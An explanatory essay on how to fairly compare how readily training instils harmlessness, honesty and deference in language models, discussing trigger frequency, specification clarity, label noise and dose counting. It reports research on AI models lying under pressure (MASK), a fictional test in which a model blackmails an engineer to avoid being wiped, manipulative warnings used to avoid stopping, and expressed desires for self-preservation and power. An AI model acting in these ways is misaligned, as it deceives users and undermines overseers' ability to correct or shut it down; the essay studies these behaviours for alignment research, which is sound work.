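# Comparing how readily training instils different traits in language models when the traits differ in how often they matter and how hard they are to specify

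## What is being compared when one trait is called easier to train than another

Companies that build chat assistants on language models, which are programs that produce text, try to give them lasting tendencies in behaviour, such as refusing to help with violence or admitting ignorance. Each such tendency is a trait. Researchers sometimes claim that one trait is easier to train than another, for instance that a model needs fewer examples to become honest than to become harmless, or that obedience to human correction would take less training than good values. Such a claim compares the amounts of training that two traits need. This comparison is harder to make than it looks, because traits differ in how often a prompt calls for them, how well people can label examples of them, and how much of each the model already has before the measured training begins.

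### How training changes a model's behaviour

The first stage of training a chat assistant is pretraining, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. Text on that scale includes writing by careful experts and by people who are confidently wrong, and the pretrained model can continue a text in the manner of either.

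Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same prediction task but changes the text. Developers assemble a smaller set of prompts with answers that show the behaviour they want, and the model learns to imitate those answers.

Preference data are comparisons in which someone reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns from many such marks to score any response. If one response scores Δ higher than another, the predicted probability that a person would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when they differ by 2. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found these predictions very well calibrated for a preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly underconfident for one also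 trained on harmlessness comparisons.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer rates them, and the optimiser makes highly rated responses more probable. The scorer may be a preference model or, where answers can be checked automatically, a program. Helpfulness and safety are hard to check this way, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines automatic checks with written rubrics applied by a judge and reward models calibrated to human judgments.

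A learning curve for a trait plots a measure of the trait against dose, the amount of training aimed at it. To compare two traits, an experimenter chooses a criterion, the level that counts as learned, and finds the dose at which each curve reaches it. The most natural meaning of "easier to train" is that a trait reaches the criterion at a smaller dose.

### Harmlessness, honesty and deference

A trigger prompt for a trait is one on which having or lacking the trait changes what the model should do. "How can I build a bomb?" is a trigger prompt for harmlessness, because a harmless model politely refuses and a model without the trait gives instructions. Askell and colleagues also ask that the model recognise disguised versions of the request, and they concede that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures. Most prompts are not triggers for harmlessness. For example, both models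 would give the same answer to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula.

Trigger prompts for harmlessness appear to be a few in every hundred. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbot services and ran two toxicity detectors over them. The first flagged 2.9% of user turns and the second 4.1%. Earlier work using the first detector had flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two older collections of conversations. These figures only roughly approximate the share of trigger prompts, because a toxicity detector can flag a swear word in an innocent question and may miss a polite request for poison, and people are presumably less likely to share their worst conversations. The refusal rate, a different kind of measure, is similarly low. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement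 Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report that an OpenAI model with standard reinforcement learning refused in 1.5% of representative everyday chats.

A user might ask, "This supplement means I can stop my blood-pressure tablets, right?" An honest model corrects the claim if the evidence does not support it, and makes clear how sure it is. Askell and colleagues include calibration in honesty (a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time), along with candour about the model's own abilities. Honesty in this sense matters in almost any answer that states a fact. In the conversations that Yan and colleagues classified, 39.6% of requests were for information and another 12.4% were for technical help, averaged over the five services. Together these make up a little over half of requests, and counting requests for advice or summaries would raise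 the share. The classifier matched human labels on only 82% of a test sample, so the shares are approximate, but the contrast with harmlessness is too large for that to matter.

Deference, which much of the literature calls corrigibility, means accepting correction, redirection or shutdown by the people responsible for the model. Jagadeesh and colleagues define it as staying steerable, seeking intent, accepting correction or shutdown, preserving oversight, and avoiding manipulation. Suppose an engineer tells a model that is moving a company's records to stop and leave the database as it is. If the model carries on, it has failed to defer. If it stops but warns that the half-moved records may be unusable unless it finishes, the behaviour is harder to label. The warning preserves oversight if it is a fair report, but it is manipulation if the model slants it to win permission to continue. A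 labeller who sees only the transcript may be unable to tell which it is.

Even people who consider deference a simple idea need examples to convey it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives labelled cases about an agent and its principal, the person it answers to. The agent fails when it is told to throw away all the food in the pantry and gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. It passes when it notices an open refrigerator, closes it without being asked, and tells the principal, because the principal can easily reopen a door but cannot unspoil food. Many sensible labellers would probably get at least one of these cases wrong without the explanation. Potham and Harms also treat an ordinary order to draw cats as an exercise of the principal's power to correct the agent. Nearly every instruction is then a trigger prompt for deference, but hardly any would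 be if deference covered only shutdown and changes of goal.

### Why the claim carries weight

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Its researchers disagree about what to aim for, and one argument for an aim is that it would be easier to train. Potham and Harms want deference to be a model's single overriding goal, partly because human values are tacit, dependent on context and prone to change, while deference has a "conceptual simplicity" that they expect to persist as models grow. They offer this as a hypothesis to test by experiment. An earlier post by Harms, *0. CAST*, discusses how ordinary training methods might be enough to produce the trait.

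Others favour related aims for similar reasons. Seth Herd argues in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* that designers of a system that follows instructions do not have to specify human values precisely and stably. He still ranked instruction-following as the easier target in the later *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, though he had "updated downward on the ease". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the argument mathematically. It argues that alignment meets complexity barriers when there are too many objectives, even for agents with unlimited computing power, so designers should settle on a small set. Hudson (2025), however, notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that existing work had not specified goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and proposes a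 construction that is meant to do so.

Most of this concerns how easy an aim is to state, which differs from how easy it is to train. Nayebi says explicitly that after choosing the small set of values, the designer still has to learn accurate proxies for them from data, and that the risk then lies in the coverage of the data and the quality of the evaluation. A trait with a one-line definition can still be hard to train if few examples bear on it or if nobody can label them consistently.

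The ranking may also depend on the training method. Askell and colleagues call honesty "more objective" than helpfulness or harmlessness and infer that more of its training could proceed without human input, for example by testing calibration on factual claims. Bai and colleagues worked with human comparisons and made honesty a secondary concern because they expected other techniques to teach it more efficiently. Their crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links, despite being told that lying isn't helpful. Honesty could therefore look easier to train with automatic checks than with hurried human judges.

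In *0. CAST*, Harms thinks it is probably a bad idea to train deference as one desirable property among many, so a poor result for deference in a mixed training set would not refute his proposal. The result would still be relevant to developers who do train several properties together, which is the setting where the comparison usually arises.

### A running example

In this invented example, a team fine-tunes one model on prompts of many kinds in random order, each paired with a response the team considers good. At intervals, the team tests the model for harmlessness and honesty on held-out prompts, using a criterion it fixed in advance for both traits. The model reaches the criterion for harmlessness after 25,000 examples and for honesty after 3,333. From this ratio, the team reports that honesty is 7.5 times easier to train.

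The arithmetic is right, and the model did pass the two tests at those points. But the team wants to conclude that honesty is easier to learn than harmlessness, meaning that a given amount of good teaching moves a model further in honesty. Four other things could have produced the gap.

- **Trigger frequency.** If far more of the prompts call for honesty than for harmlessness, 3,333 examples may contain as many lessons in honesty as 25,000 contain in harmlessness.
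- **Specification.** If the written account of harmlessness leaves more cases open, the people who write the examples will settle those cases differently, and the model has to learn from examples that disagree.
- **Label noise.** Even with a clear account to follow, labellers may make more random mistakes on harmlessness, and each wrong label undoes some of the work of the right ones.
- **Starting rate.** The pretrained model may already have been honest on most of the prompts that test honesty, which would leave it only a short way to go.

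Each of these can also work in the opposite direction and hide a real difference, so the ratio of 7.5 is no more reliable as a minimum than as an estimate.

### An old difficulty

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected separate comparisons for two traits, helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly trained the preference models on each comparison only once, so a learning curve also showed how accuracy grew with dataset size.

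For helpfulness alone, the growth was regular enough to fit with a formula:

Accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters in the preference model, D is the number of comparisons, and accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons on which the preference model's choice matches the crowdworker's. If the logarithm is the natural one, doubling the data adds about one percentage point of accuracy, so a dose to criterion can be very sensitive to the criterion chosen. Raising the criterion by one point nearly doubles the data needed, and a 7.5-fold difference in data, the size of the gap in the running example, corresponds to only three points of accuracy. The formula describes how well a preference model predicts people's choices, which is only indirectly related to how helpful the finished assistant is, but on any curve that flattens in this way,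 small differences in performance correspond to large differences in dose.

Scaling became less predictable when the mixture included red-teaming data. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably because these data came from a distinct distribution. Trends were somewhat more consistent for either trait alone than for the two together, so harmlessness was not erratic in itself. The traits also conflicted, since a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Giving the scarcer harmlessness comparisons two or three times their normal weight raised the average accuracy over the two traits, so the curves depended partly on a weighting that the experimenters could choose. The labels were also noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of the comparisons both had judged.

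The closest parallel to the running example comes from the reinforcement learning stage. Bai and colleagues periodically checked whether the model they were training gave higher probability to the better response in held-out comparisons. It did not seem to improve on the harmlessness comparisons. They suspected this was because too large a fraction of the training prompts were about helpfulness, so the lack of improvement may not mean that harmlessness is hard to train.

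## Specifying traits that are unequally hard to define

The team in the running example needed a written specification of each trait from which to make examples and labels. The people applying the two specifications would have needed quite different information.

### What a labeller has to know

A labeller can usually judge harmlessness from the prompt and the reply. If a reply lists the parts of a pipe bomb, nothing outside the transcript is likely to change the verdict. Hard cases mostly concern where to draw the line. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, which shows harassing intent even if the model refuses. A summary of a public forum thread, on the other hand, may contain harassment that the user never wanted. They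 therefore label intent and content separately, but the labeller can judge both from the conversation.

Honesty depends on what the model believes, which the transcript doesn't show. Suppose a model tells a user that the US poverty rate in 2020 was below 5%, when it was 11.4%. The same statement would be a lie if the model knew the correct figure and an honest mistake if it believed the wrong one.

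Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test around this difference. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept the statement as true. They use "belief" only to mean the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. The test has four steps and uses 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the poverty rate was above 5%.

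1. The model answers a pressure prompt, a situation written by a person in which a false answer would serve some other goal.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that the belief is stable.
3. A second language model, acting as judge, converts each answer into a value for the proposition ("above 5%" or "not above 5%").
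4. A program compares the values. Statement against belief gives honesty, and belief against the true answer gives accuracy.

Evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief don't count as lies. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every pressure prompt would get a perfect score.

Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The models date from early 2025 or before and differ in much besides size, so the negative correlation doesn't prove that scale makes models lie. It does show that accuracy is a poor substitute for honesty. A labeller who judged honesty only by checking answers to neutral questions against an encyclopaedia would have concluded that the larger models were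 more honest.

One of MASK's six kinds of example doesn't need the separate questions, because the labeller already knows which facts the model had. In these examples, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) gives the model the facts privately and encourages it to give the user a false account.

A labeller judging deference has to know what the people in charge want and who among them has authority. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a fictional test in which a model reads a company's email and learns that someone called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. If the model blackmails Kyle, its response is easy to label. In one transcript, though, the model considers raising concerns with management about the rushed timeline and decides against it because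 the company's leaders have already approved the wipe. A labeller who did not know about the approval could not tell whether such an appeal would protect oversight or obstruct it.

Scenes like this rarely occur in chat, so someone who labels ordinary conversations could work for months without seeing one. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of chat in which the model had no tools (software functions it can call). Kutasov and colleagues now think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail.

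### Disputed definitions, hidden facts and unlike situations

People may disagree about what a trait includes. Berlin and Swanda's company, Cisco, had three documents on harassment that conflicted on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about constitutions, the written principles that some developers use to train a model. "Be helpful" and "be harmless" conflict on every request that is both useful and dangerous, and listing both principles doesn't settle which takes priority.

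More examples don't settle the question either. If 70% of labellers consider the criticism acceptable and 30% call it harassment, a model trained on a million of their labels will learn the 70:30 split very precisely. The developer can go with the majority, but then the answer depends on whom it happened to hire. The specification lacks a ruling. Berlin and Swanda look for missing rulings by giving models from different companies the same definition and finding the conversations they label differently. They then amend the text. Their detailed definitions led to up to 57 times less disagreement between models than one-paragraph versions. They did not test whether more labels would have done as well, so the claim that data cannot settle a dispute rests on the argument rather than on their experiment.

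When labellers can't see the fact that determines the correct label, additional labels repeat the same errors. If labellers reward replies that sound candid, the model learns to sound candid, and a larger data set teaches this more thoroughly. The remedy is a procedure that reveals the missing fact, but it can take more work. MASK usually needs four to six answers from the model for each example, whereas a harmlessness label needs one.

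A trait can also be clear in each case yet cover cases that have little in common. Non-violent crime, one of Berlin and Swanda's categories, includes copyright infringement, drug manufacture and computer intrusion. A model that has learned to refuse requests for drug recipes may have learned little about handling requests for pirated films. This is the only one of the three difficulties that more data could plausibly fix, because examples of new situations add information that earlier examples lacked.

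The new examples have to be varied, however. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in their tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. In another experiment, they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to existing chat exercises about harmful requests, without changing the requests. The model improved noticeably faster on tests in which it had to act by itself, even though the added tools were useless for the exercises.

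Traits that cover many kinds of case often have disputed boundaries too. A one-paragraph definition of non-violent crime, for example, covers many kinds of offence and leaves open which offences belong to it. A team should therefore look at what its labellers disagree about before it pays for more labels.

### Making two specifications comparable

Specifications for different traits should have the same form and roughly the same length, so that no trait benefits from a better text. Kutasov and colleagues used short texts like this as instructions when they generated training responses. Their texts for deference and honesty each have two sentences and about thirty words. Even at that length, a writer makes choices about what the trait includes. The deference text is about leaving important decisions to humans and does not mention shutdown. The honesty text does not mention uncertainty, which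 has its own text, although Askell and colleagues counted calibration as part of honesty.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes standardisation on a larger scale. The researchers started with a list of 211 behaviours in Anthropic's constitution, cut it to 106 with an automatic filter, and ended with 66, whose wording a language model condensed into one format. One of the filter's three checks was whether someone could describe a reply that clearly fits the behaviour and another that clearly opposes it. This check is sensible if the aim is clean data, but it tends to remove the traits that are hardest to specify, and a comparison among the rest can't show how readily training would have instilled the removed ones.

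Specifications of equal length can leave very different amounts open to interpretation. To measure this, two people should independently write a specification for each trait, and one grader should apply both versions to the same prompts and replies. If both versions lead to the same labels, the writers probably had the same trait in mind. Having two labellers apply a single specification is a weaker check, because their agreement may only reflect an arbitrary ruling by its writer.

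Berlin and Swanda's comparison of definitions from several organisations comes close to this test. They had GPT-5.4 apply each definition to 392 conversations based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and compared the results with human labels. Any two sets of labels differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. Some of this contrast is probably an artefact, because HarmBench has no hate-speech category and most of its conversations are presumably clear negatives under any definition of hate speech. A team comparing traits should count disagreements only on trigger prompts.

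In the running example, suppose the two harmlessness specifications lead to different labels on 20% of trigger prompts, and the two honesty specifications on 5%. A model that perfectly reproduced one writer's labels would match the other writer's on 80% of these prompts for harmlessness and 95% for honesty. If the team trained on one writer's labels, tested on the other's and set the criterion at 90%, the model could meet it for honesty but not for harmlessness, however well it had learned.

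The same model should generate the examples for both traits. Kutasov and colleagues gave a model the relevant part of the constitution and had it rewrite each response. When they left this step out, the rate of misaligned behaviour after training was 19% instead of about 1%. If only one trait's examples were rewritten this way, the rewriting could easily account for the whole difference between the traits.

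The same model should also grade both traits, and it must be able to apply the longer specification. Berlin and Swanda's definition of harassment is over 300 lines long. GPT-5.4 Mini applied their definitions almost as consistently as the full GPT-5.4, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano had about ten times as much disagreement. A weak grader would put the trait that needs the more elaborate specification at a disadvantage.

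Before any training, the team should put each specification in a model's prompt and measure how well the model behaves. If it behaves badly even then, slow learning during training may be due to a poor specification or a model that cannot apply it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) ran this check for one trait, a moderate aversion to gambling with resources. With the specification in the prompt, four models did about equally well. The researchers then trained the models to behave the same way without the prompt. The two Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The specification was clear enough for all four, so the difference must have arisen in training.

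The prompted score is only a rough ceiling, because the best trained version of each Qwen model did better than its prompted counterpart on questions in unfamiliar formats. The check for deference also has to include situations such as an order to shut down in the middle of a task, since a model can score well in ordinary chat without facing one.

### Specific and general principles

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) specified five unwanted traits in the same form, writing four principles for each. The traits were stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on an identity of one's own. The researchers generated questions about each trait and had a chat model write two responses to every question. A feedback model then chose the better response according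 to a principle drawn at random from that trait's four. They trained one preference model on all of these choices.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether preference models scored the harmless answer above the risky one, using nine sets of about 1,000 questions. Statements of a desire for survival were the easiest to detect. A model with 52 billion parameters also did reasonably well on risk-seeking and the desire for power, but it lagged on the other sets. Performance jumped somewhere between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a ranking of the traits based on the smaller model would have partly reflected its size.

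The 175-billion-parameter preference model also did better when the responses came from a 6.4-billion-parameter chat model than when they came from a much larger one. Kundu and colleagues suggest this is because the small model's responses were more varied.

In their most relevant comparison, Kundu and colleagues kept the questions and responses fixed and replaced the specific principles with general ones, such as preferring the response that someone who deeply loves humanity would choose. On some traits, the resulting preference model did almost as well as the one trained with specific principles. On insistence on identity, it chose correctly only about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this result is closer to a failure, although they present it as evidence for the general approach. They suspect that the connection between an AI's claims to an identity and the good of humanity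 is tenuous. If so, the same general specification can give much less guidance on one trait than on another.

This experiment tested what a preference model can detect in written statements, and the models are now old. It is still one of the few experiments in which researchers changed only the specification.

### Rules, reasons and descriptions of character

More recent specifications often describe a character, whereas earlier constitutions mostly gave instructions for choosing between two responses. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". They trained three openly available models on these statements and found that hostile prompting disrupted the trained characters less than characters created by instructions in the system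 prompt.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote and compared 12 constitutions for risk aversion. Some used statements of identity such as "I am risk-averse", and others used procedures that began "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Statements of identity worked better on all four models. Adding worked examples of gambles usually made the results worse, especially for the Gemma models. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitutions' text.

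This is good evidence that wording matters, but it covers only one trait. Pretraining text contains many risk-averse people and presumably fewer characters who calmly accept their own shutdown. A bare "I am deferential" might therefore convey less to a model than "I am risk-averse", even though the two sentences have the same form.

Including reasons in the training data also seems to help. When Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the responses in their temptation scenarios so that the assistant reasoned about its ethics and values, misaligned behaviour fell to about 3%, compared with 15% when the assistant only avoided the bad action. Nearly tripling the data lowered the rate to about 1%. A different data set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms,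 and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training on the reason for a behaviour also improved generalisation in toy models.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less of an effect. They trained a model on each of three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, another gave the reason that the constitution assigns them, and the last derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. The resulting models differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. The last constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That is an odd reason to refuse to help someone build a weapon, and a better one might have had more effect. The paper also cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the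 rules to excuse breaking them.

A description of character with reasons is probably better than rules for training, though the evidence is thin for any particular trait. Rules may be better for grading. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2026 constitution on how clear rules are predictable and easy to evaluate, while judgment adapts better to new situations. A team could train from a description of character and grade from rules, provided it did so for both traits. If resources allow, it should also repeat the training with rules alone, because a change in the traits' ranking would suggest that the original result was mainly due to wording.

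### When a fairer specification describes another trait

The easiest way to make two specifications equally clear is to narrow the trait that is harder to define, but the result may be a different trait. Honesty about checkable facts, for example, is much easier to label than honesty in general. MASK has this limit because Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded lies of omission and questions with disputed answers. A model that recommended an investment fund without mentioning the fees would pass. A specification of deference that covers only stopping on command is too narrow in the same way, since a model could stop every time and still manipulate the people in charge.

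The objection is right, and the team should at least rename what it measured. If it trained factual honesty, it can claim that factual honesty was easier to train than harmlessness. It can also keep the broad specification for testing. Suppose the model reaches 95% on checkable facts but only 70% on a test that includes omissions and overconfidence. Then the dose at which it passed the narrow test is weak evidence of how much training honesty in the ordinary sense needs.

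Whether to equalise how clearly the traits are specified depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer budgeting for deference will have to pay for the rulings, for staged shutdowns and for labellers who can find out who had the authority to give an order. These costs are part of what makes deference hard to train, so a comparison that excludes them would underestimate the developer's budget. A researcher who wants to know whether models learn deference readily once it is clearly taught has good reason to exclude them. The developer could therefore correctly find deference the harder trait to train even if the researcher correctly finds it the easier one.

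## Counting training dose when a trait matters on only some prompts

Even with clear specifications, the running example would have been questionable because of how the team counted doses. It counted all 25,000 examples towards harmlessness and all 3,333 towards honesty, although many had no obvious bearing on the trait. To count only the relevant examples, the team has to know how many of its prompts call for each trait.

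### Measuring trigger frequency

Trigger frequency is the share of prompts in a stated collection that are trigger prompts for a trait, meaning prompts where the trait should change the reply. A labeller should judge this from the prompt itself, regardless of its source. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 100 questions from the harmful part of the data released by Bai and colleagues, and noticed that a few were negative but not clearly harmful, such as "Why does Breaking Bad suck?"

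The team has to say which collection of prompts it measured, because how often a trait matters can vary widely between collections. Harmlessness comparisons made up 31% of Bai and colleagues' main dataset, while toxicity detectors flagged 3% to 4% of the user turns in the ordinary chats that Yan and colleagues gathered. Someone who applied the chat figure to the training set would estimate about a ninth of the actual number of relevant comparisons. The team should therefore count the training dose from a sample of its own training prompts.

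Suppose it labels 1,000 of them and finds 20 triggers for harmlessness, which gives 2%. A suitable 95% interval for a small share p in a sample of n prompts is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here the interval is about 1.3% to 3.1%, so any dose the team converts with this frequency is uncertain by more than a factor of two. For a rare trait, the relative margin is roughly 1.96/√k, where k is the number of triggers found. Twenty triggers give a margin of about 44% either way. To reduce it to 20%, the team would need about 100 triggers, which means labelling about 5,000 prompts. Common traits need far fewer labelled prompts for the same relative precision. If 600 of the same 1,000 prompts are triggers for honesty, the interval is only 57% to 63%.

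Labelling 5,000 prompts by hand is tedious, and a team may prefer to use a classifier. But even a good classifier can badly misjudge a rare trait. Suppose 2% of prompts really are triggers, and the classifier misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag nearly 3.8% of all prompts, almost double the true share. If the team measures both kinds of error on a hand-labelled sample, it can correct for them:

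True frequency = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (1 − false-flag rate − miss rate)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0376 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.10), or 2%. The result is sensitive to the estimated false-flag rate. If the team had estimated that rate at 1% instead of 2%, it would have arrived at 3.1%.

### From total examples to relevant dose

Relevant dose counts only the examples built on trigger prompts:

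Relevant dose = trigger frequency × total examples

Suppose that in the running example 2% of the 25,000 examples were relevant to harmlessness and 60% of the 3,333 were relevant to honesty. The relevant doses are then 500 and 2,000. The team had reported that honesty was 7.5 times easier to train, but harmlessness looks 4 times easier when only relevant examples are counted.

The size of the reversal is as uncertain as the frequencies. If the true frequency for harmlessness is between 1.3% and 3.1%, its relevant dose is between 325 and 775, and harmlessness looks between 2.6 and 6.2 times easier. It would still look easier throughout this range, but the team shouldn't report "4 times" as exact. If the team can label every example it used, it can count the triggers directly and avoid the sampling error.

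The formula also counts all trigger prompts for a trait equally, although some teach it better than others. Bianchi's group trained some models on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. A question and an instruction each count as one trigger prompt, but training on questions was less effective on this test.

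Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrate RLHF*, found a similar difference between kinds of harm. They separated prompts containing explicitly harmful material from prompts that express a harmful intent without it. Performance on harmful intent stopped improving much after about 3,000 examples, while performance on explicit material kept rising as examples increased towards 100,000. They think this is because handling explicit material requires knowing many facts, for instance that acetomorphine is heroin while acetaminophen is a painkiller. When they let the model look things up and reflect on its answer, its score on explicit material rose from 73% to 90%. A relevant dose for "harmlessness" that combines the two kinds of prompt therefore depends on their proportions, which the team should also report.

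### What to hold equal

A team that designs the training set in advance can equalize the doses in several ways. These suit different purposes, and a trait that does better under one can do worse under another.

| What the team holds equal | Example | What the team can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Total examples in a natural mix | 10,000 ordinary prompts, with about 200 triggers for harmlessness and 6,000 for honesty | Which trait improves more when a developer trains on ordinary requests |
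| Number of trigger prompts, with filler | 1,000 triggers for one trait and 9,000 prompts that are triggers for neither | Which trait improves more for a given number of lessons |
| Share of trigger prompts | 10% triggers in both training sets, whatever their size | Which trait needs a larger training set when both have the same place in the mix |
| Tokens or training steps | Both runs stop after the same number of tokens or updates | Which trait improves more for a given amount of computing |

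To test the claim that a model learns honesty more readily than harmlessness, the natural choice is to give both runs the same number of trigger prompts and the same filler, meaning prompts on which neither trait makes a difference. Suitable filler is easy to find for harmlessness but hard to find for honesty, since most ordinary requests involve facts, which leaves requests such as writing poems or changing formats. Prompts that ask for a fact would then stand out, so the model might learn to be careful whenever it sees one, and it might do better on honesty than it would if trained on an ordinary mix.

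Counting tokens can change the comparison again, because refusals are short. Suppose a refusal takes 50 tokens and a careful factual answer takes 300. The 500 refusals in the running example then contain 25,000 tokens, and the 2,000 honest answers contain 600,000. Harmlessness would look 24 times easier to instil than honesty per token of relevant response, instead of 4 times easier per relevant example.

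Steps are difficult to hold equal along with everything else. An optimiser updates the model once per batch of examples, so

Steps = examples × passes through the data / batch size

If one training set is ten times larger than another, a team that wants the same number of training steps on each has to repeat the smaller set ten times or use smaller batches for it. A model probably learns less from its tenth pass over a refusal than from its first.

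Many experimenters fix the training recipe and let the number of updates vary with the size of the dataset. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained a small Qwen model for safety with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate preference model. They used between 100 and 63,094 pairs, always with two passes and a batch size of 256. By the formula above, the largest set gave about 490 updates and the smallest at most two. With 100 pairs, the model complied with harmful requests about as often as before training. This may be because 100 pairs contain too little information, or only because two updates are too few to change a model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their curves describe practical scaling under a fixed recipe and do not isolate the effect of the quantity of data.

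How much a model learns from an example also depends on the training method. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) added 100 harmful prompts to 20,000 ordinary examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. When they trained it to imitate safe replies to the harmful prompts, it still gave harmful responses to 70 of 178 hateful instructions. When they instead paired the prompts with harmful replies and penalised the model for producing text with a similar meaning, it gave harmful responses to only 5.

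*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations to push it towards a bad answer and then trains it to give the good answer anyway. The standard version used 4,947 harmful prompts with refusals. The new version replaced these with 66 short personality statements. Given a statement such as "I insult people", the model had to reply that it did not agree.

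After 30 steps of the new version, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model complied with almost none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. After 100 steps of the standard version, attacks still succeeded about 5% of the time. Merzouk and colleagues warn that the two versions' steps aren't comparable. Each step of the new version included four updates on one batch, so the model trained on every statement repeatedly. The standard version also trained on ordinary prompts after each step to preserve the model's other abilities.

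None of the 66 statements was a request for dangerous help, so by the formula for relevant dose, the model received no training in harmlessness. Qwen3 had already had safety training, so the statements may have mostly strengthened an existing habit of refusing. But the method also partly worked on Mistral-7B, which started out much less cautious. Its compliance with direct harmful requests fell from 79% to 33%. Relevant dose is a reasonable unit for comparing traits when the method and the style of the examples are the same for both, but it makes little sense as a universal measure of how much training a trait needs.

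### Count or share

When we use relevant dose, we assume that 500 trigger prompts teach a model about as much in a set of 25,000 prompts as in a set of 1,000. If the trigger prompts' share of the set matters more than their number, the conversion is wrong and the comparison is still biased against rare traits.

The best-known experiments on the quantity of safety data varied the number of safety examples and their share of the training data together, so they don't show which matters. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Falcon models on 20,000 general instructions and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples, which made up 0.5% to 9.1% of the total. Without any safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. With 500 to 1,000, its responses became substantially less harmful. Bianchi and colleagues describe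 the amount that works both as 3% and as a few hundred examples. For a developer with two million training examples, 3% would be about 60,000, far more than a few hundred.

Lu and colleagues repeated this kind of training with similar results. As they raised the number of safety examples from 100 to 1,000 and kept the 20,000 ordinary examples fixed, harmful responses to the 178 hateful instructions fell from 70 to 10. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 2 found in 2023 that safety data did not noticeably affect a model's helpfulness as long as there was enough helpfulness data.

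Larger experiments suggest that this reassurance has a limit. Tan and colleagues mixed safety examples with about 260,000 general ones and trained two models. These are their results for Qwen2-7B:

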